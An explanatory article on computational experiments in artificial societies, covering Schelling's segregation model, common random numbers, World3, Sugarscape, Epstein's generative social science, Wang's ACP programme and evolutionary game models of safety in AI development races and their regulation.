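# Computational experiments in artificial societies as a tool for studying technology governance and social risk

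## How a computational experiment in an artificial society works

An artificial society is a computer model of many agents interacting in a shared environment. Each agent represents a person, a firm, an institution or an AI system, and it observes its situation, decides what to do and acts. Researchers build these models to study the outcomes of those interactions. In a computational experiment, they change one feature of the society, such as a regulation or the design of a product, run the model many times with and without the change, and compare the outcomes. Epidemiologists compare vaccination programmes this way, and economists compare tax rules. Researchers increasingly use the same method to study new technologies, including AI.

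The method is attractive for studying new technologies because of the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British historian of science. Early in a technology's life, governments could still change its course, but nobody knows its harms well enough to say what to change. By the time the harms are plain, companies, users and institutions have adapted to the technology and resist control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds the dilemma real but less crippling than its starkest version. Regulators have coped well where harm comes through familiar physical channels (a new engine still emits known pollutants), and where engineers could build layers of precaution into a system, as in nuclear power and civil aviation. They have had more trouble where the harm depends on how people and governments respond to an innovation, or where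 the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined capability. In those cases chemistry and engineering give little early warning, but a model of people responding to one another might give some.

*From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists three obstacles to testing a policy on a whole society: trials cost too much, the law rules them out in areas such as defence and social security, and a trial that goes wrong can hurt people. Even in a permitted trial, researchers cannot observe the same person's life both with and without the policy. In a simulation, they can run both versions on the same population. However, the results concern the simulated population, and applying them to a real one takes further evidence.

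### The parts and the five steps

Besides agents, an artificial society has an environment (the streets, network or market where agents meet) and interaction rules, which determine how one agent's action changes what others see or can do. A run is one execution of the model. Most models involve chance, which the computer imitates with a sequence of random-looking numbers. The seed is the number that sets this sequence, so the same model with the same seed gives the same run. The collective outcome is whatever the researcher measures across the whole population, such as an average price, a count of infections or a degree of segregation.

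*Computational Experiments* (Xue, Yu and colleagues, 2023) formally describes an agent by six components: fixed traits, a changing state, the events it perceives, a decision procedure, a set of possible actions, and constraints. In a housing model, for example, a household's ethnic group might be a fixed trait and its address part of its changing state. The household might perceive the make-up of the houses next door, decide by a rule such as "leave if fewer than half the neighbours are like us", and choose among the available moves, constrained by the supply of empty homes.

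Ma, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Experiments Meet Large Language Model Based Agents*, divide the work into five steps, a scheme that grew out of a Chinese research programme called ACP:

1. Model the society. The researcher decides who the agents are, what they observe and how they act. For a model of a particular city this includes inventing a population whose ages, jobs and households add up to the published totals, because records on every individual rarely exist.
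2. Build the experimental system. This means programming the model, often on a ready-made platform such as NetLogo or Repast, and deciding where the intervention enters: in single agents, in the way groups interact, or in conditions across the society.
3. Design the experiment. The researcher picks the outcome, the factors to vary, and the number of runs. Combinations multiply fast. Ten factors with three settings each make 59,049 versions, before anyone repeats a version with a second seed, so large experiments test a chosen sample.
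4. Analyse it. The researcher compares runs that include the intervention with runs that leave it out, and the mean difference estimates the intervention's average effect within the model.
5. Verify it. The researcher checks the input data, the process inside the simulation and the results against the real system, and then goes back to revise the model.

### Schelling's row of neighbours

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the American economist Thomas Schelling asked how much residential separation individual choices could produce without organised discrimination or income differences, though he was willing to rank individual choice third in importance, behind those two causes. His model is small enough to work by hand. Each agent belongs to one of two groups and wants at least half of its neighbours to be from its own group. An agent with too few such neighbours moves to the nearest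 place that meets this demand, without anticipating later moves.

A simplified version has twelve agents in a row. An agent's neighbours are those directly to its left and right, so it is content if at least one of them matches it. An agent at either end has only one neighbour, which must match.

```
Start:              X X O X O O O X X O X O
After first move:   X X X O O O O X X O X O
After second move:  X X X O O O O X X X O O
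```

The agents in places 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, counting from the left, start out discontented and take their turns in that order. The O in place 3 steps over the X on its right and joins the three Os beyond. That X now has another X beside it, so it stays put. Next, the O in place 10 steps over its right-hand neighbour and joins the O at the end. This makes the remaining two agents content, so the row settles after two moves.

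The number of matching adjacent pairs rose from 4 of 11 at the start to 8 at the end, while a random shuffle would average 5. The agents' preferences did not require this much separation. A row of alternating pairs (XXOOXXOOXXOO) would have satisfied every agent with 6 matches. The extra separation is a side effect of moving. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the agent leaves and the one it joins, and an arrival makes similar agents more likely to stay and different ones more likely to leave.

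Schelling himself used a row of 70 and counted the four nearest agents on each side as neighbours. Twenty-six agents began discontented. The row settled into six blocks averaging about twelve members, 81.5% of all neighbours matched, and 30 of the 70 had no neighbour from the other group at all. He then scattered 138 counters over a board of 208 squares. There the average share of matching neighbours rose from about half to roughly four-fifths. (James Sakoda had published a checkerboard model of his own one issue earlier in the same journal, as Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, recounts.)

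### Turning the model into an experiment

So far this is a demonstration. An experiment compares two versions of a model that differ in one feature. On a board like Schelling's, where discontented agents jump to a randomly chosen empty square, a researcher could test what happens when the share of similar neighbours that agents demand rises from 30% to 50%. The seed fixes the starting layout and the random choices that follow. The researcher runs both versions with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on. The figures below, which are invented, give the average percentage of similar neighbours at the end of each run.

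| Seed | 30% threshold | 50% threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 85 | 14 |
| 2 | 76 | 87 | 11 |
| 3 | 68 | 83 | 15 |
| 4 | 74 | 90 | 16 |
| 5 | 71 | 85 | 14 |
| Mean | 72 | 86 | 14 |

The estimated effect is the mean difference, 14 percentage points. Dividing the standard deviation of the five differences, 1.87 points, by the square root of the number of seeds gives a standard error of 0.84 points, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. With only five seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.3 points either side of the mean.

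Sharing seeds helps because a layout that happens to start out clustered tends to push both versions up together, and the subtraction removes that common part. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the general formula. For $n$ pairs of runs, let $s_0^2$ be the variance of the outcome across the runs without the change, $s_1^2$ the variance across the runs with it, and $c$ the covariance between the two, which is positive when paired runs tend to come out high or low together. The standard error (SE) of the mean difference then follows from:

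$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(s_0^2 + s_1^2 - 2c\right)$$

In the invented data, the two variances are 7 and 9.5 and the covariance is 6.5, so the bracket equals 3.5. Dividing by 5 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.84, as before. With unrelated seeds, the covariance term would drop out and the standard error would be 1.82. Matching the precision of the five shared seeds would take about 24 runs of each version.

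In practice the gain is often smaller, because a shared seed guarantees the same list of random numbers in both runs but not that each number serves the same purpose. Buffalo and colleagues illustrate this with a vaccine that does nothing. The program draws one extra number per vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, which shifts every later draw along the list, so people recover and infect one another differently even though the vaccine had no effect. One additional discontented agent on the segregation board shifts the draws in the same way. To prevent this, Buffalo and colleagues compute each random number from the seed plus a label for the event, such as "agent 12's choice in round 3". *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) aligns the draws by giving every type of decision its own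 stream of numbers, which in some applications cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold. Ordinary seed-sharing still gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect, but the estimate is less precise than with aligned draws, and it is meaningless to ask whether one particular agent would have fared better under the other policy.

Testing two settings is also rarely enough. Brian Hayes's *The Math of Segregation* (American Scientist, 2013) describes what happens on a grid of a few thousand squares as the threshold rises. Up to 25%, the final map looks much like the random start. Towards 50%, blotches and stripes form, and around 75% each group gathers into one large region. Above that, the agents never settle and the groups stay thoroughly mixed. A researcher who extrapolated from only 30% and 50% would have predicted strong segregation at these highest thresholds. Hayes also worries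 that small changes to the movement rule, such as sending agents to the nearest suitable place instead of a random one, can alter the results a great deal. This is the problem of robustness, or whether a conclusion survives reasonable changes in how the model is built.

The standard error measures only the noise from random draws, so it reflects none of this. Running a thousand seeds would shrink it towards zero whether the model was good or bad.

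### Three uses and the evidence each needs

How much the quality of the model matters depends on what the researcher wants from it.

One use is to explain a mechanism. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce strong separation, but not that they did so in any actual city. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that when several sets of rules generate the same pattern, each is only a candidate explanation. Schelling himself warned that the overall pattern usually reveals little about individual motives. *The Schelling Model* (2012), a short web note, calls the model beautiful and profound but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America arose. To establish that a candidate explanation is the right one, a researcher needs evidence about behaviour from outside the model. Hayes mentions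 a study of Chicago census records, which found that the neighbours who matter to people choosing a home may live within about 150 metres. That supports the assumption that households react to their immediate surroundings, but not the rest of the model's explanation.

Researchers can also use a model to explore what could go wrong with a policy and under which conditions. For this purpose the rules need only be plausible, but researchers have to test a wide range of assumptions, including inconvenient ones. If harm appears in 3% of the settings tried, that does not mean the probability of harm is 3%, because the researchers chose the settings and nobody knows how likely each one is.

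In their 2023 survey, Xue and colleagues sort applications into explaining, forecasting and optimising. Forecasting requires stronger evidence than explaining. A forecast deserves trust when the model has already matched data not used to build it, preferably data on how people responded to a similar change. Optimising, the search for the best policy, involves a forecast for every candidate policy, so it needs at least the same evidence. It probably needs more, because a search through thousands of policies will tend to pick out those the model overrates.

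### Verification, calibration and validation

Three terms for checking a model are easy to confuse. Verification asks whether the program does what its designer intended. A programmer could feed in the twelve-agent row above and see whether the computer reaches the same final row. The useless vaccine makes another good test: if outcomes change when an intervention does nothing, and each event keeps its own random number, then the code has a fault. (The fifth step in the list above bears the name "verify" but covers more ground, including comparison with the real world.)

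Calibration means choosing the model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. A researcher could adjust Schelling's threshold until the board was as segregated as Chicago. The match would be little evidence for the model, because the researcher chose the threshold to produce it, and a model with different rules could probably match Chicago too.

Validation tests whether a model represents its target well enough for a particular purpose, since no model is valid for every purpose. The delivery-rider experiment by Xue and colleagues studies why riders compete by working ever longer hours for little extra income, and which platform policies might stop this. It simulates 100 riders in a grid city with ten commercial zones over 3,600 steps, which represent a month. The simulated riders spent an average of 4.05 hours a day actively delivering, against 4.02 hours in records from the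 delivery company Zomato. This close match supports the model as a description of ordinary working days. It is much weaker evidence about policy, because a model can reproduce today's hours and still get wrong how riders would react to a new pay rule. The records also come from an Indian company, while the study's main example of the problem is Meituan, a Chinese one.

### Four kinds of agent

What counts as validation depends on what sits inside the agents, and research on technology governance uses four kinds.

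Fixed-rule agents, like Schelling's, follow rules the researcher wrote, so anyone can trace an outcome back to the rule that caused it. But those rules are the researcher's assumptions about behaviour, and if real people adapt to a policy in a way the rules leave out, the model will miss it.

Learning agents change their behaviour with experience. They may repeat whatever brought rewards, copy successful neighbours, or inherit strategies from earlier generations that did well. The researcher specifies the agents' goal and how they learn, and their behaviour follows from those. A simulated shop might arrive at a pricing strategy that nobody programmed. That result can depend heavily on technical settings, such as how quickly the agent learns, that have no obvious counterpart in a real firm.

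In some artificial societies, a large language model makes the agents' decisions. The researcher gives each agent a description of its situation and a persona, a text specifying the person or institution it represents, and the model's reply becomes the agent's action. Ma and colleagues expect these proxies to reason more flexibly and vary more richly than rule-following agents. They also note that a language model draws on far more knowledge than the person it represents has, that it can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and that nobody can yet determine from its internal workings why it gave a particular answer. The varying answers undermine comparisons that rely on shared seeds. In the delivery experiment, where a language model also made the riders' decisions, the researchers ran it on their own machines with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness in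 its choice of words) at zero so that runs would repeat.

Finally, researchers put AI agents into a simulated society to study the agents themselves. The software may be the same as when agents stand in for people, but here the surroundings must be realistic, and the agents don't need to behave like humans. For example, to study what trading bots will do to one another, researchers need to give them realistic tasks, incentives and other agents to deal with, as well as the tools and permissions they would have once a company put them to work.

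## Where the method came from and what its founders claimed

Social scientists took up simulation almost as soon as they had computers. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) dates the first doctoral thesis in social science based on computer simulation to only about five years after ENIAC, the first programmable computer, began work in the 1940s. Early researchers most often justified simulation as a way to run experiments that would be impossible with real people. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of AI, added that programming exposes gaps in a theory, because a simulation will not run if its author forgets a necessary mechanism. This is only partly true, because a program stops when a step has no instruction but still runs when its author has overlooked a cause.

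### Simulated voters and a simulated world

Ed Greenfield, an American political consultant, set up the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959 to forecast how voters would react to a candidate's choices. The historian Jill Lepore describes the project in *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future* (Bunk). A team under Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, pooled election returns and opinion polls going back to 1952, then sorted voters into 480 types and issues into 52 clusters. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) gives Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower-income women as an example of one type. To test a campaign move, the program estimated how each type would respond, then added up the responses, weighted by how many voters of each type lived in each state.

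Greenfield and Pool promised precise predictions. They suggested that a strong civil rights speech might lose the Democrats 2 to 3% of the vote in several Southern states they would win anyway, and gain them half a percent in a crucial Northern one. After John F. Kennedy won the 1960 election, Harper's Magazine reported that results from the company's "People Machine" had supported a firm stand on civil rights and an open challenge to anti-Catholic bigotry. Mnookin notes in *Before Google and Facebook* (2020) that Kennedy had done both. But according to Digital Trends, it remains unclear whether anyone in the campaign acted on the company's reports. A single narrow victory also could not have confirmed a half-percent effect.

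Simulmatics later sold its methods for counterinsurgency in Vietnam and closed in 1971, as Spicer recounts in *The People Machine* (2020). *Mind the Gaps* (2026) attributes the company's failure to overreach, because it offered to model everything from dishwasher purchases to insurgencies and so could rarely ground or test its predictions. Two other political scientists of the period, Cherryholmes and Shapiro, did check their simulation against actual votes, which *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) describes as rare even in recent work on how opinions spread. The People Machine also lacked the interaction that defines an artificial society, since its voter types reacted to the candidate but never to one another.

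*The Limits to Growth* (1972), which a team around Donella and Dennis Meadows wrote for an international group called the Club of Rome, dropped individuals altogether. Its model, World3, follows the whole planet from 1900 to 2100 in five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution. It uses system dynamics, a technique that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had developed for managing companies. Each sector contains stocks, and flows fill or drain them:

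$$\text{stock}_{t+\Delta t} = \text{stock}_t + \Delta t \times (\text{inflow}_t - \text{outflow}_t)$$

Population is a stock, and births and deaths are its flows. Stocks also affect flows, so pollution lowers food production and hunger raises deaths. In the standard run, resources run out by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food and population fall steeply. With twice the initial resources, the collapse still happens, but pollution causes it.

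The book sold 10 million copies and, as Nordhaus recalls in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), convinced many people that an "era of limits" had begun. A group at the University of Sussex answered with a critique longer than the original. Brian Hayes's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), written after he had translated the program line by line, shows where the trouble lies. World3 has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and starting values, many of them rough guesses, and the team never analysed the resulting error. Some choices have no obvious right answer. Life expectancy depends on health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding, and the modellers had to decide whether to add these influences or multiply them. If health services fall to zero, adding merely removes their contribution, while multiplying brings life expectancy to zero. (World3 multiplies,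 then forces the answer to stay between 20 and 80 years.)

In the model's defence, Graham Turner compared its output with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported a close match. But the standard run shows growth in those years, so the match is little evidence for the later collapse. The team also insisted that its graphs showed only "dynamic tendencies", which is hard to reconcile with Forrester's advice to a congressional committee to curtail investment in industry and food production.

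Aggregation is World3's most important limitation for anyone studying regulation. The model calculates food per person as a global average, so it cannot represent famine in one country and plenty in another. It also cannot directly represent a rule that changes what particular firms or households do, so the modeller has to guess the rule's total effect beforehand. An agent-based model represents firms and households separately and computes the total from what they do.

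### A laboratory for information technology

*Artificial Societies* (Builder and Bankes, 1991), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, proposed the method for almost exactly the purpose that concerns technology governance today. Builder and Bankes argued that the most important policymaking of the coming decades would happen where information technology met social change. Governments would badly want policies to control and exploit the technology, they argued, but would probably understand its effects on different cultures and social structures too poorly to design them. They therefore proposed a long-term programme of basic research in which scientists would create societies in a computer laboratory and study them under different "information overlays".

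An overlay can be read as a pattern of who can communicate with whom, and how. A researcher might give one simulated society a single state broadcaster and give an otherwise identical society fax machines as well, then compare how a protest spreads. Fei-Yue Wang, the Chinese engineer whose own programme is discussed below, wrote in *Social Computing* (2008) that the role of television and fax in the political upheavals of Eastern Europe had inspired the proposal.

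Builder and Bankes claimed far less than Simulmatics had. They expected the laboratory to yield theories and a body of research that could inform policy, rather than estimates of vote shares. They were presenting a plan and had no results to report. RAND published it in a series reserved for informal papers.

### Sugarscape

The best-known artificial society of the 1990s had nothing to do with information technology. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, at the Brookings Institution in Washington, built Sugarscape for their book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996). It is a grid on which sugar grows, thickly in some places and thinly in others. As Tyson explains in *Artificial Societies* (1997), an agent's range of vision and its metabolism (the sugar it burns at each step) stay fixed for life, while its wealth, the sugar it has stored, can change. In the basic version, a step runs as follows:

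1. The agent looks as far as its vision reaches and picks the free square with the most sugar, or the nearest of these if several tie.
2. It moves there and gathers all the sugar.
3. It burns what its metabolism requires and stores the rest. If it has nothing left, it dies.
4. Sugar grows back on the grid, up to each square's limit.

To study wealth, Epstein and Axtell also let agents die of old age and replaced each dead agent with a newcomer. A few agents end up with much of the sugar, even though these rules don't depend on how rich an agent already is.

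An invented example illustrates why. If agents save 0, 1, 2 or 3 units of sugar per step and are 20, 40, 60 or 80 steps old, there are sixteen combinations, which we can assume are equally common. Leaving aside the sugar an agent was born with, its wealth is its saving rate times its age. Saving rates and ages are evenly spread, but most combinations give modest wealth, and only the oldest agents with the highest saving rate reach 240 units. The richest quarter of agents hold 58% of the sugar, and the poorer half hold 13%. In the full model, the landscape adds to the differences because agents with better vision find the rich squares first.

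Part of this inequality is the gap between older and younger agents. If every agent saved 2 units per step, the oldest would still own four times as much as the youngest. So a skewed distribution on the grid is weak evidence about inequality between social classes, even if it resembles the distribution of national wealth.

Epstein and Axtell later added trade, reproduction, inheritance, pollution and disease to Sugarscape. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that such programs let social scientists "rerun history", changing one variable at a time. In their 2025 review, Xue and colleagues value Sugarscape only as a source of ideas, because its agents' rules drew only weakly on social theory and nobody used data to check how far its results reproduced real regularities.

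Meanwhile the approach was becoming a field. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert and the cognitive scientist Rosaria Conte edited *Artificial Societies* (1995), a collection on what developments in AI meant for social research, and in 1998 Gilbert founded the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation. Abstract models like Sugarscape dominated for years. Xue and colleagues describe how some modellers then adopted a rival principle of starting with a detailed model that fits the evidence and simplifying it only where the evidence allows.

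### Does growing a pattern explain it?

Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, gave the field its boldest claim. To explain how a social pattern arose, he argued, a researcher must place varied agents in a suitable environment, let them interact by simple local rules, and see the pattern form. His motto was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." In logical notation:

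$$\forall x\,(\neg Gx \rightarrow \neg Ex)$$

Here $Gx$ means that someone has grown pattern $x$ in a model, and $Ex$ that someone has explained how it emerged.

Epstein meant this as a criticism of a habit in economics, where theorists often account for a pattern by proving that it is an equilibrium, a state that nobody has reason to leave. In Schelling's row of neighbours, for example, an arrangement of alternating pairs (XXOOXXOOXXOO) is stable, but proving this doesn't explain how agents starting from a jumble would reach it.

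One objection, which also applies to Schelling's model, is that many different rules can produce the same pattern. Landlords who turn one group away could produce the same map as residents with mild preferences about their neighbors. A ban on discrimination would transform a city segregated by landlords but not one segregated by preferences, so a regulator needs to know which model is right and cannot tell from the map.

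Epstein accepted from the start that rules which grow a pattern are only a candidate explanation for it, though he held that there is no explanation without growing the pattern. He compared this with a mathematical procedure that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, although no plant grows that way. Where several candidates fit equally well, he wanted researchers to go back to evidence about individuals, perhaps in the psychology laboratory. Epstein's *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) repeats that growing a pattern is necessary but not sufficient to explain it, and calls a surplus of candidates "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment". He now wants to use computers to find more candidates, by starting from the pattern and evolving sets of rules that produce it. *Exploring social theory integration in agent-based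 modelling using multi-objective grammatical evolution* did this with a model of alcohol use calibrated to data. The search found many alternative rules with different trade-offs, and left experts to judge which were credible.

The Artificial Anasazi project, which Epstein helped to build, shows what growing a society in simulation can add when good data exist. The Anasazi farmed Long House Valley in Arizona until about 1300 AD, when they disappeared from it. Archaeologists had reconstructed the valley's rainfall, soil and potential maize harvests for each hectare and year. The modellers placed simulated households where real ones had stood in 800 AD, gave them rules for choosing homes and fields, and ran the simulation for five centuries. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and crashed around 1300, but it was generally too large and never disappeared. Epstein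 concluded that the valley could still have fed some people, so something besides the environment, perhaps institutions or culture, probably drove the last of them away. A wrong rule about farming or family size could also produce the mismatch, so his explanation is a lead for archaeologists more than a finding. Still, unlike most of Simulmatics' forecasts, the model could be checked against evidence and found wrong.

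Epstein's reply makes his claim logically sound, but someone still has to do the hard work of finding out how individuals really behave, and a new technology may have few users to observe. The "necessary" half of the claim also depends partly on how "explanation" is defined. A randomised trial can show that a vaccine prevents disease without anyone growing an epidemic in a simulation, and most people would say the trial had explained something. Epstein's practical argument is better. During the COVID-19 pandemic, equations for whole populations could estimate how many people needed vaccination, but persuading frightened and misinformed individuals to accept it required understanding how they decided.

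### Running the model beside the real system

Fei-Yue Wang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, wanted to use artificial societies to help run real ones. His ACP programme, which dates from 2004, is named after its three parts: artificial societies, computational experiments and parallel execution. The previous section covers the first two. Parallel execution means running one or more artificial systems alongside the real one, so that each helps to correct the other.

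Wang borrowed the idea from industrial control, where a controller uses a mathematical model of a process, such as a chemical reaction, to steer it towards a desired state. He distinguished three uses. For training, the artificial and real systems are normally disconnected. For evaluating plans, they are connected intermittently. For control, the artificial system tracks the real one continuously. In a city's traffic centre, for example, sensors might show that a junction is clearing more slowly than the model predicted. Engineers would adjust the model, test several signal timings on it, apply the best one to the streets and compare the next measurements with the forecast.

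Because nobody can model a society exactly, Wang also proposed treating the artificial society as another possible version of the real one and counting the behaviour of the two as "equivalent" for purposes of analysis. He called this a forced compromise. It is a large one, because whether the two behave alike is usually what is in doubt. Repeated correction can reduce that doubt where feedback comes quickly, as it does with traffic. But the effects of a social media law may take years to appear, and by then they are mixed with the effects of other changes. And if officials act on a warning from the model, they never see whether the harm would have happened otherwise.

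Xue, Wang and others have recently restated the founders' ambitions while conceding more limitations. Their 2025 history of the field presents ACP as the turning point from "toy models" to practical use, but Wang is a co-author, so the account is hardly neutral. In the second part, from 2026, Xue and colleagues describe computational experiments as "parallel worlds" that reveal cause and effect, but they grant that agent-based models often fail to convince people that their mechanisms operate in reality. To make the models more convincing, they want modellers to tie both the agents' rules and the collective outcomes to data and then vary the assumptions, though they acknowledge that the data are often too thin for a full calibration.

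### The makers' assumptions

Anthropologists have raised the concern that researchers build their own cultural assumptions into simulations, a problem that more data would not necessarily fix. For *Silicon Second Nature*, Stefan Helmreich studied researchers in artificial life, many of them at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. According to a review in Times Higher Education, he argued that their ideas about gender, kinship, race and economics had shaped the digital creatures they built. Helmreich wrote mainly about self-replicating programs, but his argument also applies to policy models. Drennan (2005), in *The Human Science of Simulation*, found that modellers of artificial societies tend to locate the source of action in an individual's thinking, which is itself a cultural preconception. Orr and Lansing (2025), in *Artificial societies*, still list researchers' cultural assumptions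 among the main criticisms of the method.

In Sugarscape, each agent gathers sugar for itself and keeps whatever it does not eat. If households pooled their sugar, or neighbours fed the hungry, the same landscape would produce a different distribution of wealth. Private accumulation is therefore one cause of the inequality in the model, and a modeller who takes it for granted could easily attribute the whole result to differences in eyesight and metabolism.

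A simulation at least puts such assumptions in code, where a critic can find one, replace it and run the model again. In a critical history from 2002, Lansing argued that simulation also helps to answer the complaint of the philosophers Karl Popper and Theodor Adorno that descriptive statistics merely mirror society as it is. But someone has to notice the assumption first, and a team testing one of Builder and Bankes's information overlays might give every agent its own telephone and let it decide alone what to believe, without asking how news travels in a village where six families share a handset.

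## Game models of AI races and AI regulation

Most models of competition between AI developers rest on a short list of assumptions. Each developer only chooses whether to take safety precautions, and a few parameters determine the outcome. The models use evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 to analyse contests between animals. It works out which strategies spread through a population when successful agents gain imitators (or, in biology, offspring). Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reviews how his group at Teesside University and its collaborators applied the method to AI. Han co-wrote nearly all the studies below, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

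### A race between two developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets up the basic race. Two developers each need $W$ steps to reach a prize $B$, such as dominance of a market for AI. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost $c$ for precautions. An unsafe developer skips the cost and completes $s > 1$ steps per round. The first to finish takes the prize, and a tie splits it. Each round, the two also share a smaller income $b$ from existing products, in proportion to their speeds.

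A developer that always skips precautions to move faster has probability $p_r$ of losing everything it has gained, and one that skips them half the time has half that probability. Unsafe developers may also get caught in any round and lose that round's income.

In the main example, $W$ is 100, $B$ is 10,000, $b$ is 4, $c$ is 1 and $s$ is 1.5. The prize is then worth 100 per round, so $b$ and $c$ hardly matter. Leaving them out gives the following average payoffs per round, with figures for a disaster risk of 0.6:

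| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | $B/2W$ = 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | $(1-p_r)\,sB/W$ = 60 | $(1-p_r)\,sB/2W$ = 30 |

Two safe developers earn 50 each. Either could raise its payoff to 60 by dropping its precautions, which would leave the other with nothing. If both drop their precautions, they earn 30 each.

### How a strategy spreads

The model has a population of 100 developers, who all race against one another in pairs. From time to time one developer compares its average payoff, $f_{\text{own}}$, with that of another chosen at random, $f_{\text{other}}$, and copies the other's strategy with probability

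$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(f_{\text{other}}-f_{\text{own}})}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly payoffs affect imitation. At zero, a developer copies another with probability 0.5 regardless of payoffs, and at high values developers nearly always copy the more successful strategy. Suppose half the population is safe and half unsafe, with the payoffs in the table. Safe developers then earn about 25 on average and unsafe ones about 45. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches with probability 0.88, while the reverse switch has probability 0.12.

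Imitation alone eventually leaves everyone with the same strategy. Han and colleagues therefore let developers try a different strategy at random, but so rarely that the population settles on one strategy before the next trial. They compute the chance that a strategy tried by one developer spreads to all the others, then use these chances to calculate the share of time the population spends with each strategy in the long run. The strategy with the largest share is the one "social dynamics" select.

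Reaching that long run can take a very long time. At a disaster risk of 0.9, selection in the model favours safety, but a lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones still loses every race. On the simplified payoffs, about 19 developers would have to be safe at once before safety had the higher payoff. The frontier of AI also has far fewer than 100 companies. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) concede that large companies may plan ahead more and imitate less than developers in the model do, but they defend the model as a first approximation.

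### The two thresholds

Safety is collectively better when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones:

$$\frac{B}{2W} > (1-p_r)\frac{sB}{2W} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}$$

Whether imitation also selects safety depends, in a large population, on which strategy earns more when the population is evenly split. That means comparing the sums of the table's two rows:

$$\frac{B}{2W} + 0 > (1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\frac{sB}{2W}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

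With $s$ at 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, which separate three zones. Above 0.78, in the "compliance zone", developers come to take precautions without a regulator. Below 0.33, in the "innovation zone", they skip precautions and are better off on average. Between the thresholds, in the "dilemma zone", all developers would do better if they all took precautions, but imitation leads them to skip them. In the model, a regulator has a reason to demand precautions only in the dilemma zone.

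The dilemma zone has two parts that call for different remedies. Up to a risk of 0.67, a developer gains by skipping precautions even when everyone else takes them, so a regulator has to change the payoffs. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer no longer gains by being the only one to skip precautions. An industry that was already safe could therefore stay safe for a long time, and a credible assurance that rivals are taking precautions might be enough.

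The upper threshold rises to 0.94 with five teams in each race, because a larger field is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins. Adding developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move changes neither threshold, because the lead from one unsafe round is enough to win.

The advice reverses when the prize is so distant that income from current products matters more. With $b$ at 4, $c$ at 1 and nobody detecting unsafe work, developers who copy their rival's last move prevail over unsafe ones at any risk above 0.25. Yet unsafe development earns developers more on average up to a risk of 0.5. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes promote risk-taking in slow races. This result depends partly on the chosen values, since precautions here take half of a safe developer's income.

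### How the accounting shapes the zones

Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones, but in 67 rounds instead of 100. Because the model averages payoffs per round, this is a 50% gain. Averaging makes sense if a developer starts another, equally valuable race as soon as one ends, but less sense for a one-off prize such as lasting supremacy in AI. If developers care about the total prize, safety is collectively better at any risk above zero, so the innovation zone disappears. The upper threshold becomes two-thirds, whatever the speed advantage.

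The model also assumes that when disaster strikes the winner, nobody gets the prize. If a surviving rival collected it instead, and disasters struck developers independently, the dilemma zone would shrink from 0.33–0.78 to roughly 0.58–0.59, with payoffs averaged per round as before. A surviving rival is plausible if "disaster" means the ruin of one company, but much less so if it means the ruin of the industry.

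Most importantly for public policy, "collectively better" refers to the developers' average payoff. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this focus because AI development, unlike nuclear arms races, may expose developers and their immediate users to many of the most severe risks first. But a 30% chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone only because the average leaves out users and bystanders. Han and colleagues also modelled disasters that hurt rival developers. When the prize was large, this changed neither threshold, because a safe developer who is losing the race has almost no payoff left to lose.

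### Sanctions, rewards and promises

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), gave developers ways to influence one another's speed. A punisher always takes safety precautions and gives up some of its own speed to slow down a rival that has just skipped them. In practice, it might report misconduct or refuse to share technology. A rewarder also always takes precautions, and gives up some speed to help a safe rival go faster.

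Punishment reduces unsafe development in the dilemma zone, even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. If it stops both, neither finishes, but punishers can still win prizes when racing one another, and safe development prevails throughout the zone. However, when punishment slows the punisher only a little and the rival a lot, punishers also take over in the innovation zone, and developers there give up fast work that would have been beneficial on average.

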